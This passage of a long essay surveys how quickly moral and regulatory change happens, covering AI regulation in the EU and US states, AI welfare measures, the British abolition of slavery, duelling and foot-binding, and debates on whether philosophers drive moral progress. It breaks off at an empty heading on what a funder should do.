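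AI companies lobbied both for and against regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable models. Around the same time, the company was lobbying the EU not to class general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk. Several large companies also fought hard against binding rules, including a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. This doesn't fit well with some critics' suspicion that talk of extinction was meant to distract regulators from present harms, or to burden smaller rivals with rules they couldn't afford. Lobbying better explains why the rules were weak than why they came so fast.

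The existing ideas had been available since at least 2014, so they can't explain the timing either. They do help explain how diplomats agreed on a text within five months, because others had already spent years working out what loss of control meant. Most likely, ChatGPT made the issue unavoidable, as the ventilator had done for brain death, and diplomats drew on the earlier work for their wording. With only one such episode, nobody can say how much more slowly governments would have acted without the scientists or the funding.

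### Did governments adopt more than the vocabulary?

Green argues that technology ethics in practice is "vague and toothless", and that companies use its language to deflect criticism and avoid regulation, which is known as *ethics-washing*. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the same charge against the EU's expert group, of which he was a member. The group had planned to name "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger said that industry representatives and others had the phrase removed.

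Some direct evidence suggests that principles alone do little. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and two colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from their work. Telling some of them to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics made no measurable difference to their answers. The experiment used only a questionnaire, so it can't rule out slower effects, such as changes in what a profession considers normal.

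Google's principles had a more visible effect for a while. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protests probably did more than the principles to end the contract. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, and such promises are weak safeguards because a company can withdraw them when its interests change.

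Binding rules don't guarantee a change in practice either. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. In a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may therefore not be breaking the law.

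Governments' commitments on loss of control were also fragile. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither body was set up with the power to block a model's release.

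Still, vocabulary can turn into law. Five years after Metzinger's complaint, the AI Act banned social scoring, although it left out military AI altogether.

### The rules in force in December 2026

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| EU bans on eight practices, including social scoring | Apply since February 2025 |
| EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | Applies since December 2026 |
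| EU duties for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
| EU labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Apply since August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |
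| California's law on the most advanced models | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's law on the most advanced models | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| Illinois's law on the most advanced models | Signed in July 2026 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Rewritten in May 2026, due to apply from January 2027 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the nine banned practices, which also include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must now take measures against several kinds of risk, including "loss of human control", and companies that break the rules can be fined. This enforcement began in August 2026, twelve years after Bostrom's 2014 book.

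The EU has postponed its main fairness rules. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards explaining what the rules required, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, so the Commission proposed a delay. Based on the dates in Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the amendment took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the original law took 39 months from proposal to publication. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards.

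White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment also eased the requirements for some categories of business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the law regulates too much and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly allow more time.

In the United States, the states have passed most of the laws on AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that the White House had given no sign of taking any state to court.

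California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's requires large developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. Illinois's adds yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The auditors check whether companies follow their own policies, and the companies still decide most of what those policies contain. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, defends this approach as the right start for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

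Colorado moved in the opposite direction on fairness. In 2024 it passed a broad law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. After industry criticism and constitutional challenges, legislators replaced it before it took effect. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the new version covers more kinds of software. The new law mainly requires companies, though, to tell people when AI is involved in a decision, explain bad outcomes, and let people correct errors and ask for a human review.

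Governments took up loss of control much later than fairness, but the rules on loss of control are currently firmer. This may be because they apply to a handful of companies that had mostly promised to do something similar already, while fairness rules apply to thousands of employers, banks and public offices. The balance could change again. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

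### AI welfare

AI welfare is a much more recent case. In November 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and eight colleagues, including Jonathan Birch and David Chalmers, published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have enough agency to matter morally, though they didn't claim that any existing system was conscious. They concluded that companies should acknowledge the issue, test their systems for signs of consciousness or such agency, and prepare policies.

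Anthropic announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025, five months after the report. In August it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and in November, a year after the report, it promised to preserve its publicly released models instead of deleting them.

The lags look very short, but Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the report, had joined Anthropic before it came out, so the company was already interested. The measures were also cheap, and most users will never notice them. If the start date is 1964, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked whether robots could have civil rights, the lag to 2025 is 61 years.

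Experts disagree widely about AI consciousness. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and about 3 percent said the same of existing ones. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people will wrongly campaign for their rights. Idaho and Utah had already passed laws against recognizing AI systems as legal persons, in 2022 and 2024, before the report appeared.

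## How did abolition and other moral revolutions happen?

The abolition of slavery, the standard example of a moral revolution, changed what millions of ordinary people would accept, whereas the rules described so far mostly apply to doctors, regulators and companies. People had been making the moral case against slavery for about a century before the British campaign began. Campaigners then needed 20 years to end Britain's slave trade and another 26 to end slavery in most of its empire.

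### Britain from 1688 to 1838

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, asked their fellow Quakers how anyone could own slaves and still treat others as they would want to be treated. Several Quaker meetings passed the protest along without acting on it, and it was forgotten until 1844. Other Quakers kept raising the subject, and in 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers began expelling members who refused to free their slaves. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains that Quakers had no fixed creed, so dissenters could change the group's views from inside more easily than in other churches.

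In 1772 an enslaved man named James Somerset won his freedom in an English court. He had escaped from his owner, who recaptured him and put him on a ship bound for Jamaica. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ruled that English law didn't allow this. The ruling didn't affect slavery in the colonies. In 1783 Mansfield heard an insurance dispute about the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown 133 Africans overboard, and remarked that legally they might as well have been horses. The House of Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition against the slave trade the same year (Morgan, 2010, *Ending the Slave Trade*).

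In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. UK Parliament's *The history of petitions* counts more than 100,000 signatures on the 1788 petitions. By 1792 there were 400,000 in a country of about ten million people, according to *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (Oldfield, 1998). That year the Commons voted by a large majority to end the trade in 1796, but the House of Lords never agreed.

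The campaign grew this fast partly because townspeople already knew how to organise a petition. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* describes how Plymouth residents first signed a request for the mayor to call a public meeting, as they did for other town business. Lawyers supplied nearly a quarter of the signatures on the largest surviving request, from 1826. Plymouth's committee also drew the first version of the famous diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*.

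In 1791 enslaved people rose up in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. The revolt helped the abolitionists at first, because they could argue that shipping in more Africans made such uprisings more likely. But reports of massacres, and a war with revolutionary France from 1793, made reform look dangerous and set the campaign back. It recovered only after Saint-Domingue became independent as Haiti in 1804. In 1806 abolitionists persuaded Parliament to stop British ships from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies and conquered islands, by arguing that this trade strengthened Britain's rivals. That ended about three quarters of the British slave trade, and Parliament banned the rest in March 1807.

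Most abolitionists expected slavery to die out once planters could no longer buy new captives. It didn't, and in 1823 campaigners began petitioning for gradual emancipation, though many later called for it to be immediate. After a revolt broke out in Jamaica in late 1831, the colonial authorities executed more than 300 enslaved people, which shocked many British voters. The Reform Act of 1832 then removed many pro-slavery members from Parliament, as The Week's *How slavery was finally abolished across the British Empire* points out.

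The Slavery Abolition Act of August 1833 freed more than 800,000 people. The government paid slave owners £20 million, which *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes as part of the compromise that got the act passed. This was about £25 for each person freed and 40 percent of government spending that year, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). The freed people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

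| Start date | Endpoint | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Germantown protest, 1688 | Ban on the British slave trade, 1807 | 119 years |
| Benezet's book on the slave trade, 1771 | Ban on the British slave trade, 1807 | 36 years |
| London committee, 1787 | Commons vote for gradual abolition, 1792 | 5 years |
| London committee, 1787 | Ban on the British slave trade, 1807 | 20 years |
| London committee, 1787 | Slavery Abolition Act, 1833 | 46 years |
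| Campaign for emancipation, 1823 | Slavery Abolition Act, 1833 | 10 years |

The first lag is the weakest measure, because the campaigners of 1787 couldn't have drawn on a protest that everyone had forgotten. The 36 years from Benezet is the best figure for how long the idea took. The lags from 1787 and 1823 measure how long an organised campaign took.

### Did slavery stop paying?

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition had economic causes. *Not Made by Slaves* (2022), a review of Bronwen Everill's book of that name, summarises his argument that profits from Caribbean slavery helped create industrial capitalism in Britain, and that British capitalists turned against slavery only when it got in the way of further growth. If Williams was right, the date of abolition depended mainly on the sugar business, and better campaigning couldn't have brought it forward by much.

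Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) replied that British slavery was near the height of its potential in 1807 and that the ban damaged Britain's own economy. He credited the ban to public pressure instead. Morgan's figures support him. In the decade of the ban, the British Caribbean produced about 60 percent of the world's sugar and half of its coffee, and the decline came afterwards.

A later essay in The New York Review of Books concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis but could have separated the colonies' profits more clearly from their structural weaknesses. David Ryden has since defended a narrower version of the thesis, in which a glut of sugar shortly before 1807 weakened the planters' resistance.

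Some planters even stood to gain from a ban. Those in older colonies such as Barbados needed few new captives, and a ban would raise the price of the people they already owned and hold back competitors in newer colonies. According to one report from 1792, the planters' lobby would have accepted abolition if Parliament had chosen 1800 as the date instead of 1796. Economic interests may therefore have shifted the date by several years, but they don't explain why 400,000 people signed petitions.

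Other historians have still tried to explain the petitions through economics. Thomas Haskell argued in the 1980s that people learned from international markets to notice how their actions affected distant strangers. His theory doesn't easily explain why the Dutch, who had traded across the world for two centuries, never produced a large abolition movement.

### Why the campaign began in the 1780s

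Brown found that many people in the eighteenth century learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. He compares them to people today who know how cruel it is to raise animals for meat but eat them anyway. He thinks this gap between belief and action is normal, and that the decision to act needs explaining.

Before the American Revolution, slavery benefited nearly everyone with influence in British politics, and few of them had a reason to bring it up. The quarrel with the colonies gave them a reason. American patriots blamed British merchants for shipping slaves, and the British blamed American planters for owning them. Both sides were mainly trying to embarrass each other, but the accusations worked only because both thought slavery was shameful. Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that losing the colonies also made Britons anxious about their empire, and that opposing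 the slave trade became a source of moral prestige.

Brown thinks almost every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them as abolition, and that this didn't make them insincere. Thomas Clarkson, the most important organiser, was in his twenties and wanted to make a name for himself.

Brown doesn't think abolition was inevitable. He believes slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century if Britain hadn't pressed other countries to give it up. Morgan puts more weight on forces outside Britain, because Denmark, the United States and Haiti ended their slave trades in the same decade. These decisions were connected, though. The Danish government acted partly because it expected Britain and France to ban the trade soon and then pressure smaller countries to follow.

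### Honour, duelling and foot-binding

Philosophers have looked for a general explanation of changes like this. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, a 2022 survey by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, found wide agreement that rational argument is never enough by itself, but much less agreement about how fast such changes happen.

Kwame Anthony Appiah defines a revolution as "a large change in a small time" and thinks honour drives it. People can ignore good arguments against a practice for centuries while it brings them respect, but they may abandon it within a generation once it brings them contempt.

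Duelling fits this theory well. The Catholic Church condemned duels in 1563, and English law treated killing someone in a duel as murder, but a gentleman who refused a challenge risked disgrace. The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while he was prime minister. By then newspapers were mocking duellists, and tradesmen had started duelling too, so fighting a duel no longer showed that a man was a gentleman. In 1844 the army changed its rules to say that honourable men apologise when they have wronged someone. The last fatal duel between Englishmen in England took place a year later, 282 years after the Church condemned duelling but only 16 years after Wellington's duel.

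Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years, bending the toes under to keep the feet small, because small feet helped the girls marry well. The government banned the practice in the 1660s but soon gave up. In the 1890s reformers began to appeal to national honour, arguing that foot-binding made foreigners laugh at China. They also founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family could then stop without ruining its daughters' marriage prospects. The political scientist Gerry Mackie cites figures for one rural county south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 94 percent in 1899 to zero in 1919.

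The decline of foot-binding also has an economic explanation. Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Foot Binding* (2019) describes research linking it to new schools and jobs for women and to the end of the imperial civil service examination in 1905. The examination had let men rise in status, so parents competed to marry their daughters to successful candidates. Among poorer families, foot-binding was common where women did handicrafts sitting down and less common where they worked in rice fields. National honour can't explain that regional pattern, but the examination ended during the reformers' campaign, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether the economic changes or the campaign mattered more.

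Appiah's theory of honour explains the British petitions of 1788 better than the laws that followed. People who felt that their country had lost its good name in America had a reason to sign, and Appiah adds that British workers resented slavery for making manual labour look shameful. But the theory doesn't explain why fifteen years passed between the Commons vote of 1792 and the ban on the slave trade in 1807. Parliament also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, so it can't have considered them very disgraced.

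### Do moral revolutions resemble scientific ones?

Robert Baker adapts his theory from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. Kuhn held that scientists work within a shared framework, or *paradigm*, until they run into too many *anomalies*, which are results the paradigm can't explain. A crisis follows, and a new paradigm replaces the old one. In Baker's version, dissidents notice something that accepted morality can't deal with and deliberately try to change that morality. He says many generations may pass between the first idea and a change in the community's behavior.

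The Quakers look like Baker's dissidents, and the slow start also fits Baker's account. The anomaly is harder to identify. According to Brown, people had long recognised that slavery was cruel, and nobody made a discovery in the 1780s that the old morality couldn't accommodate. The closest candidate is that an old justification for slavery lost credibility. Europeans had claimed that the slaves were prisoners from a just war whose captors had spared their lives, but by the middle of the eighteenth century many people found this ridiculous.

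Baker's theory also puts new ideas before new practices. The philosopher Julia Hermann, in Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, thinks ideas and practices change each other. Morgan gives an example from Barbados, where the planter Joshua Steele banned the whip and paid his enslaved workers in the 1780s. Abolitionists used experiments like his as evidence that people would work without force.

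Brain death is one of Baker's own cases, in which the patient on a ventilator is an obvious anomaly. Yet the first statute took two years rather than several generations, and the old standard remained alongside the new one. In 1978 the philosophers Palmer and Schagrin objected that Kuhn's terms don't apply to morality. Nigel Pleasants later answered that everyday moral practice can serve as the paradigm. His answer makes the comparison with scientific revolutions easier to defend, but it doesn't help predict how long a moral revolution will take.

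### Listening to the people harmed

Philip Kitcher thinks moral progress should begin with the complaints of people who suffer under a practice. In his 2021 book *Moral Progress*, he proposes that societies deliberately bring everyone affected into the discussion and look for a solution they can all accept. He says some of the great moral changes of the past were slow and "could also easily have gone otherwise", partly because powerful people refused to listen. On this view, progress should speed up when societies listen to the people harmed.

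About ten thousand Black people lived in Britain during the abolition campaign, and some of them were heard. Somerset's case reached the chief justice. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the *Zong*. Ottobah Cugoano was probably the first to propose that the navy intercept slave ships.

But Brown says that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all of them expected the freed people to keep working. Parliament therefore abolished slavery with far less listening than Kitcher recommends, which may be one reason it compensated the owners and made the freed people work as unpaid apprentices. The case is better evidence for Kitcher's advice about how to make moral changes than for the idea that listening explains why they happen.

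Same-sex marriage fits the explanation more closely. As more gay Americans came out to their families and colleagues, support in Gallup's polls rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015, the year the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that the rise up to 2010 came mostly from people changing their minds, not from younger people replacing older ones. The polls don't show why they did, but hearing from a gay person they knew is a plausible reason.

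### Security and the treatment of outsiders

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that people can become more inclusive under favourable conditions. In their account, people tend to exclude outsiders when disease, violence or scarcity threatens them, and to include them when life is safe and prosperous. Change should therefore come faster in secure societies and reverse in a crisis. Other writers argue that human morality evolved for cooperation inside small, competing groups, so concern for outsiders can't extend very far. *Moral progress*, a review by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), reports that Buchanan and Powell cite the abolition of slavery and the human rights movement as evidence against this view.

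The British campaign grew in peacetime, then stalled when people feared invasion and revolution, as this theory predicts. But the Dutch were prosperous too, and they kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. France abolished slavery in 1794, during a war and the Terror, partly because it needed freed slaves as soldiers. Foot-binding also collapsed while China was poor and going through revolution and civil war. Buchanan and Powell could reply that their theory is about outsiders, whereas families bound their own daughters' feet. But then the theory can't explain one of the fastest moral changes on record.

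All four explanations have selection bias, as does the seventy-year estimate. Klenk and colleagues point out that the literature mostly discusses changes its authors approve of. Baker is an exception, since he counts Nazi medical ethics as a moral revolution.

### When countries went back

France's abolition of 1794 never took effect in Martinique, because Britain had just occupied the island. It did free people in Guadeloupe, but in 1802 Napoleon legalised slavery again and his troops forced them back into it. People in Saint-Domingue, who had good reason to fear the same fate, defeated another French army.

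American lawmakers reversed themselves too. The colony of Georgia banned slavery in 1735 and allowed it from 1751. South Carolina reopened its slave trade in December 1803, when the purchase of Louisiana promised a large new market. The reopening angered the rest of the country and strengthened the case for the national ban that Congress passed in 1807.

Even lasting bans changed less than their dates suggest. Morgan estimates that about three million Africans, a quarter of everyone carried across the Atlantic, arrived after Britain's 1807 ban, mostly in Brazil. British ships had largely left the trade, but ships from other countries continued it.

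Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* that societies tend to improve morally over time because their institutions preserve the gains. France's 1794 decree abolishing slavery had little to protect it once the government, the army and the planters all wanted slavery back. Britain's 1833 abolition act was more secure, partly because slave owners had accepted compensation. Paying them was unjust to the people they had enslaved, but it left the owners with less reason to fight for a reversal.

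## Do philosophers cause moral change or justify it afterwards?

The London committee of 1787 had no philosophers on it. But Thomas Clarkson, its main organiser, had learned a great deal from Anthony Benezet's book on the slave trade, which quoted philosophers such as Montesquieu and Francis Hutcheson. These philosophers may have persuaded Benezet that slavery was wrong, or he may have already opposed it as a Quaker and quoted them because educated readers respected them. If philosophers did the persuading, paying for more philosophy might bring the next moral change sooner. Otherwise, it might only give better quotations to people who are already convinced.

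### Three hypotheses

Hill and Sevilla, in *Attempt at understanding the role of moral philosophy in moral progress*, set out three possibilities:

1. Philosophers work out new moral ideas from first principles.
2. Philosophers organise ideas that other people already have, make them respectable and spread them.
3. Moral change happens more or less independently of philosophers.

They expected the truth to be a mixture and wanted to know the proportions so they could judge which moral research is worth funding. They picked two changes, political rights for women and protection for animals, searched the web for the main steps towards each, and made an educated guess about which hypothesis fitted best.

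On women's rights, they leaned towards the view that philosophers cause moral change. Bentham seems to have derived his support for women's right to vote directly from his principle of promoting happiness. Then, between 1790 and 1792, Condorcet, Etta Palm d'Aelders, Olympe de Gouges and Mary Wollstonecraft all published arguments for women's rights. But the French revolutionaries had issued their Declaration of the Rights of Man in 1789, and de Gouges modelled her own declaration on it article by article, so a political event may have prompted much of this writing. Christine de Pizan had defended women's abilities from general principles around 1405, but no mass movement followed.

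For animals they leaned towards the second hypothesis, mainly because Ruth Harrison's facts about factory farms came before Peter Singer's theory. They also saw some support for the third in the Irish law of 1635 against ploughing by the tail. Descartes's *Meditations* came out in 1641, six years after the law, so the closeness of the dates doesn't support their inference that legislators acted in spite of his view that animals are unfeeling machines.

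Hill and Sevilla spent about eight hours on the research between them and call their conclusions weak. They point out that many of the people who believed in women's rights before the Enlightenment were probably women, who left few written records. Philosophers look more original than they were because their books survived.

### The case for influence

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) are more confident. In *Moral Uncertainty*, they credit Locke with shaping the American Revolution and constitution, Mill with advancing the campaign for women's votes, Marx with helping to bring about socialism and communism, and Singer with helping to start the animal rights movement. They also estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05 percent of its annual output of $127 trillion directly on the question of what people ought to do. That is at most about $64 billion a year.

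The four examples are good evidence of influence. The Declaration of Independence contains the phrase "long train of abuses", which comes from Locke's *Second Treatise*. Mill himself raised women's suffrage in Parliament, where in 1867 he proposed replacing "man" with "person" in a bill on voting rights and lost by 196 votes to 73.

These cases are weaker evidence that the philosophers' ideas were original. American women demanded the vote at Seneca Falls in 1848, 21 years before Mill published *The Subjection of Women*. Robert Owen's followers were calling themselves socialists before Marx wrote anything important, and Singer published 11 years after Harrison. This fits the second hypothesis better than the first. MacAskill and colleagues claim only that philosophers had influence, so their argument doesn't depend on the first hypothesis. Marx's case also shows that a philosopher can have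 enormous influence without bringing about progress.

### What the sceptics say

*Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, an online essay, argues that good arguments can circulate for thousands of years without much effect. A Buddhist scripture taught that every animal had been your mother in a past life, and the Indian emperor Ashoka forbade the slaughter of animals in the third century BCE. People now farm animals on a far larger scale and, according to the essay, more brutally. The essay predicts that this will continue until meat substitutes can compete on price or flavour.

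The essay also attributes gay rights to technology, by way of the sexual revolution, which it traces largely to the contraceptive pill, approved in the United States in 1960. The link is loose, since same-sex couples don't need birth control. The essay also includes charts in which richer countries respect human rights more, but concedes that they don't show whether wealth improves human rights or the reverse.

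A more worrying suggestion is that people often do wrong knowingly. If so, better arguments won't help much. Blaming past atrocities on false moral views is more comforting, because it implies that we now know better and won't repeat them.

In about 1785 Bentham wrote an essay of more than 60 manuscript pages arguing that England should stop punishing sex between men, then a hanging offence. He argued that such sex didn't weaken men or threaten marriage or the population. Bentham (1978) is presented as the essay's first publication, and its abstract calls the essay the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England. Bentham returned to the subject in 1814–16, but Schofield (2014), the general editor of his collected works, explains that he didn't dare publish because he thought it would ruin his reputation. In the 1930s someone cataloguing the later manuscripts added the note "Would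 be prosecuted if published today", according to Live Science's *200-year-old Text Sheds Light on Uganda's Homophobic Bill*.

Parliament legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, about 182 years after the first essay. The sceptical author concludes that progress in moral philosophy and actual moral progress were "totally decoupled" in this case. But hardly anyone had read the essay, so the case can't show whether arguments persuade people who read them.

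Bentham's published work makes a better comparison. *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (Sverdlik, 2024) explains that he originally planned his 1789 book as the introduction to a penal code. The book contained the footnote on animals that reformers later quoted, and Martin's Act followed 33 years after publication. His essay on sex between men applied the same principle but had no such readers, because he published only the argument his contemporaries would tolerate. Public opinion may therefore explain both what he published and how soon the law changed, so the comparison isn't clear evidence that publishing matters.

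One reader of the sceptical essay suggested, as a compromise, that economic conditions limit which moral views people can feasibly act on, and that ideas influence what they choose within those limits. Britain's ban on a slave trade that was still profitable fits this view well enough, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that economic conditions alone determine moral views.

### Anderson on arguments and resistance

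The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks the slavery debate shows how little moral argument can do by itself. Her article *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015) looks at the principles white American abolitionists relied on, such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God. Many defenders of slavery accepted these principles but disputed what followed from them. A slaveholder could reply that he followed the Golden Rule because he was a kind master, which is what he would want if he were a slave.

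Careful thinkers had biases too. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson compares two of Condorcet's proposals. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, since anything less violated their rights. He thought slavery violated people's rights too, but he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have taken decades to free most slaves, partly to protect their owners' fortunes.

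Anderson's remedy is *contention*, in which people openly reject the rules imposed on them and disrupt business as usual, for example by striking, protesting or running away. Contention puts pressure on the powerful and also produces evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to become slaves, which was evidence against slaveholders' claim that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers.

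She also thinks people learn what is right by trying out new arrangements, which she calls *experiments in living*. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to decide what free labour meant. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, finds that freed people in all three contested the terms of their work and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues more generally that we can judge whether a change was progress without assuming our own values are correct, by asking whether it came from a process that reduces bias or tests ideas in practice.

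Moral change can't always require contention by the victims, because the law gives some protection to animals and small children, who can't organise. Anderson could answer that the protection for animals is so weak precisely because they can't organise.

A deeper objection is that escapes count against slavery only if slaves' wishes matter. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, attributed the same escapes to a mental illness. To reject his interpretation, Anderson needs a principle that everyone's objections count, which is the sort of abstract principle she thinks settled nothing. She can still say that the principle had little effect until slaves and their allies forced people to apply it.

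### Moody-Adams on new moral knowledge

Michele Moody-Adams (1999) doubts that philosophers have much new moral knowledge to offer. In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, she argues that a totally new moral concept could never spread, because people couldn't connect it with anything they already understood. She concludes that moral progress comes from understanding familiar concepts such as justice more deeply. In her view, people in past societies can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody had discovered the right moral ideas yet, because they mostly avoided looking at what they were doing.

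Moody-Adams thinks that philosophers help interpret moral concepts but that social movements do most of the interpreting. Her *Making Space for Justice* treats movements from abolitionism to #MeToo as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action. *Moral Progress: an Introduction* (Musschenga and Meynen, 2017) summarises her further argument that reasoning often fails to change ingrained habits of perception, and that art and storytelling may succeed in these cases.

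They also report an example from the philosopher Dale Jamieson. After Parliament rejected an abolition bill in 1791, campaigners publicised the connection between sugar in English kitchens and the suffering of slaves, and at least 300,000 people joined a boycott. These people didn't need a new idea of cruelty to see that their shopping was paying for slavery.

The best reply to Moody-Adams is that a new concept can still be intelligible. American women had long put up with sexual demands from their bosses, but the term "sexual harassment" came into use only around 1975. In a 1979 book, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that harassment was a form of sex discrimination, and the Supreme Court accepted this seven years later, in 1986. The new concept could be explained in familiar words, but it made a common wrong much easier to recognise and to take to court. But activists had supplied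 the name and a legal scholar the theory, so the case counts more against Moody-Adams's view of concepts than against her doubts about philosophers.

Julia Hermann, writing for Justice Everywhere, objects that Moody-Adams usually puts insight first and practice second. Policymakers and teachers who try out new rules may come across injustices nobody had noticed, so they contribute to moral knowledge as well as applying it.

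### What evidence would separate the hypotheses

Hill and Sevilla suggest looking at whether people reached an idea independently and whose work reformers cited. Timing and comparisons between places can help as well. Each hypothesis predicts something different:

| Evidence | Philosophers originate ideas | Philosophers organise ideas | Change happens without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | The idea spreads from one source | Many people have the idea before a philosopher develops it | Unconnected groups reach the idea and act on it |
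| Citation | Reformers cite the argument while deciding what to demand | Reformers cite it once they are campaigning | Reformers rarely cite it, or add it afterwards |
| Timing | The argument comes before the movement | The movement exists first and grows after the argument appears | Change follows economic or technical shifts instead |
| Comparison | Places without the argument don't change | They change later or less | They change at about the same time |

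None of these tests is reliable alone. Timing can only rule out a cause. Campaigners cite famous names to impress people, so private letters and early drafts are better evidence than speeches. Even letters and drafts may not settle the matter. The people who worked on the *Belmont Report* disagreed about how much it had influenced the rules.

Comparing countries gives the most informative evidence, but it is hard to rule out other differences between them. France stopped punishing sex between men in 1791, while England went on hanging men for it until 1835. England was the more industrial country, so economic development doesn't explain the difference. French readers had seen Montesquieu and others criticise the old penalties in print, which suggests that philosophers helped cause the change. But the revolutionaries were also replacing the entire penal code and dropping religious offences,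 and might have dropped this one without the philosophers' criticism.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. To show that it does, researchers would have to find that the people who reasoned about an issue later changed their views, and that nothing else explained both. Rising prosperity, for example, might make people both more curious about other groups and more generous towards them. Nobody collected the necessary data for historical cases.

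Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the question. Rehren and Blunden discuss an experiment in which people judged two versions of the trolley problem. The order of the versions changed the average rating by only half a point on a seven-point scale. Some philosophers think the order matters because people who read the harsher version first then reason their way to a consistent view of the second, but there are other explanations.

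One field experiment offers some evidence that philosophy classes can change behavior. In a study reported in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to classes on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Among students whose campus food purchases the researchers could track, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. The students could also watch a video about meat, so the philosophical argument may not explain the whole drop, and the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted for years.

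Rehren and Blunden limit their criticism to reasoning as a *direct* cause, where many people reason their way to a new belief. Reasoning can also work *indirectly*, by persuading a few people whose views then spread through laws, prestige or social pressure. This is the more likely route for philosophers, and it is easier to trace. For example, Jonathan Birch's team had to convince a government department, not the whole British public, that crabs can probably suffer, and the department left written records.

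### What a funder should do

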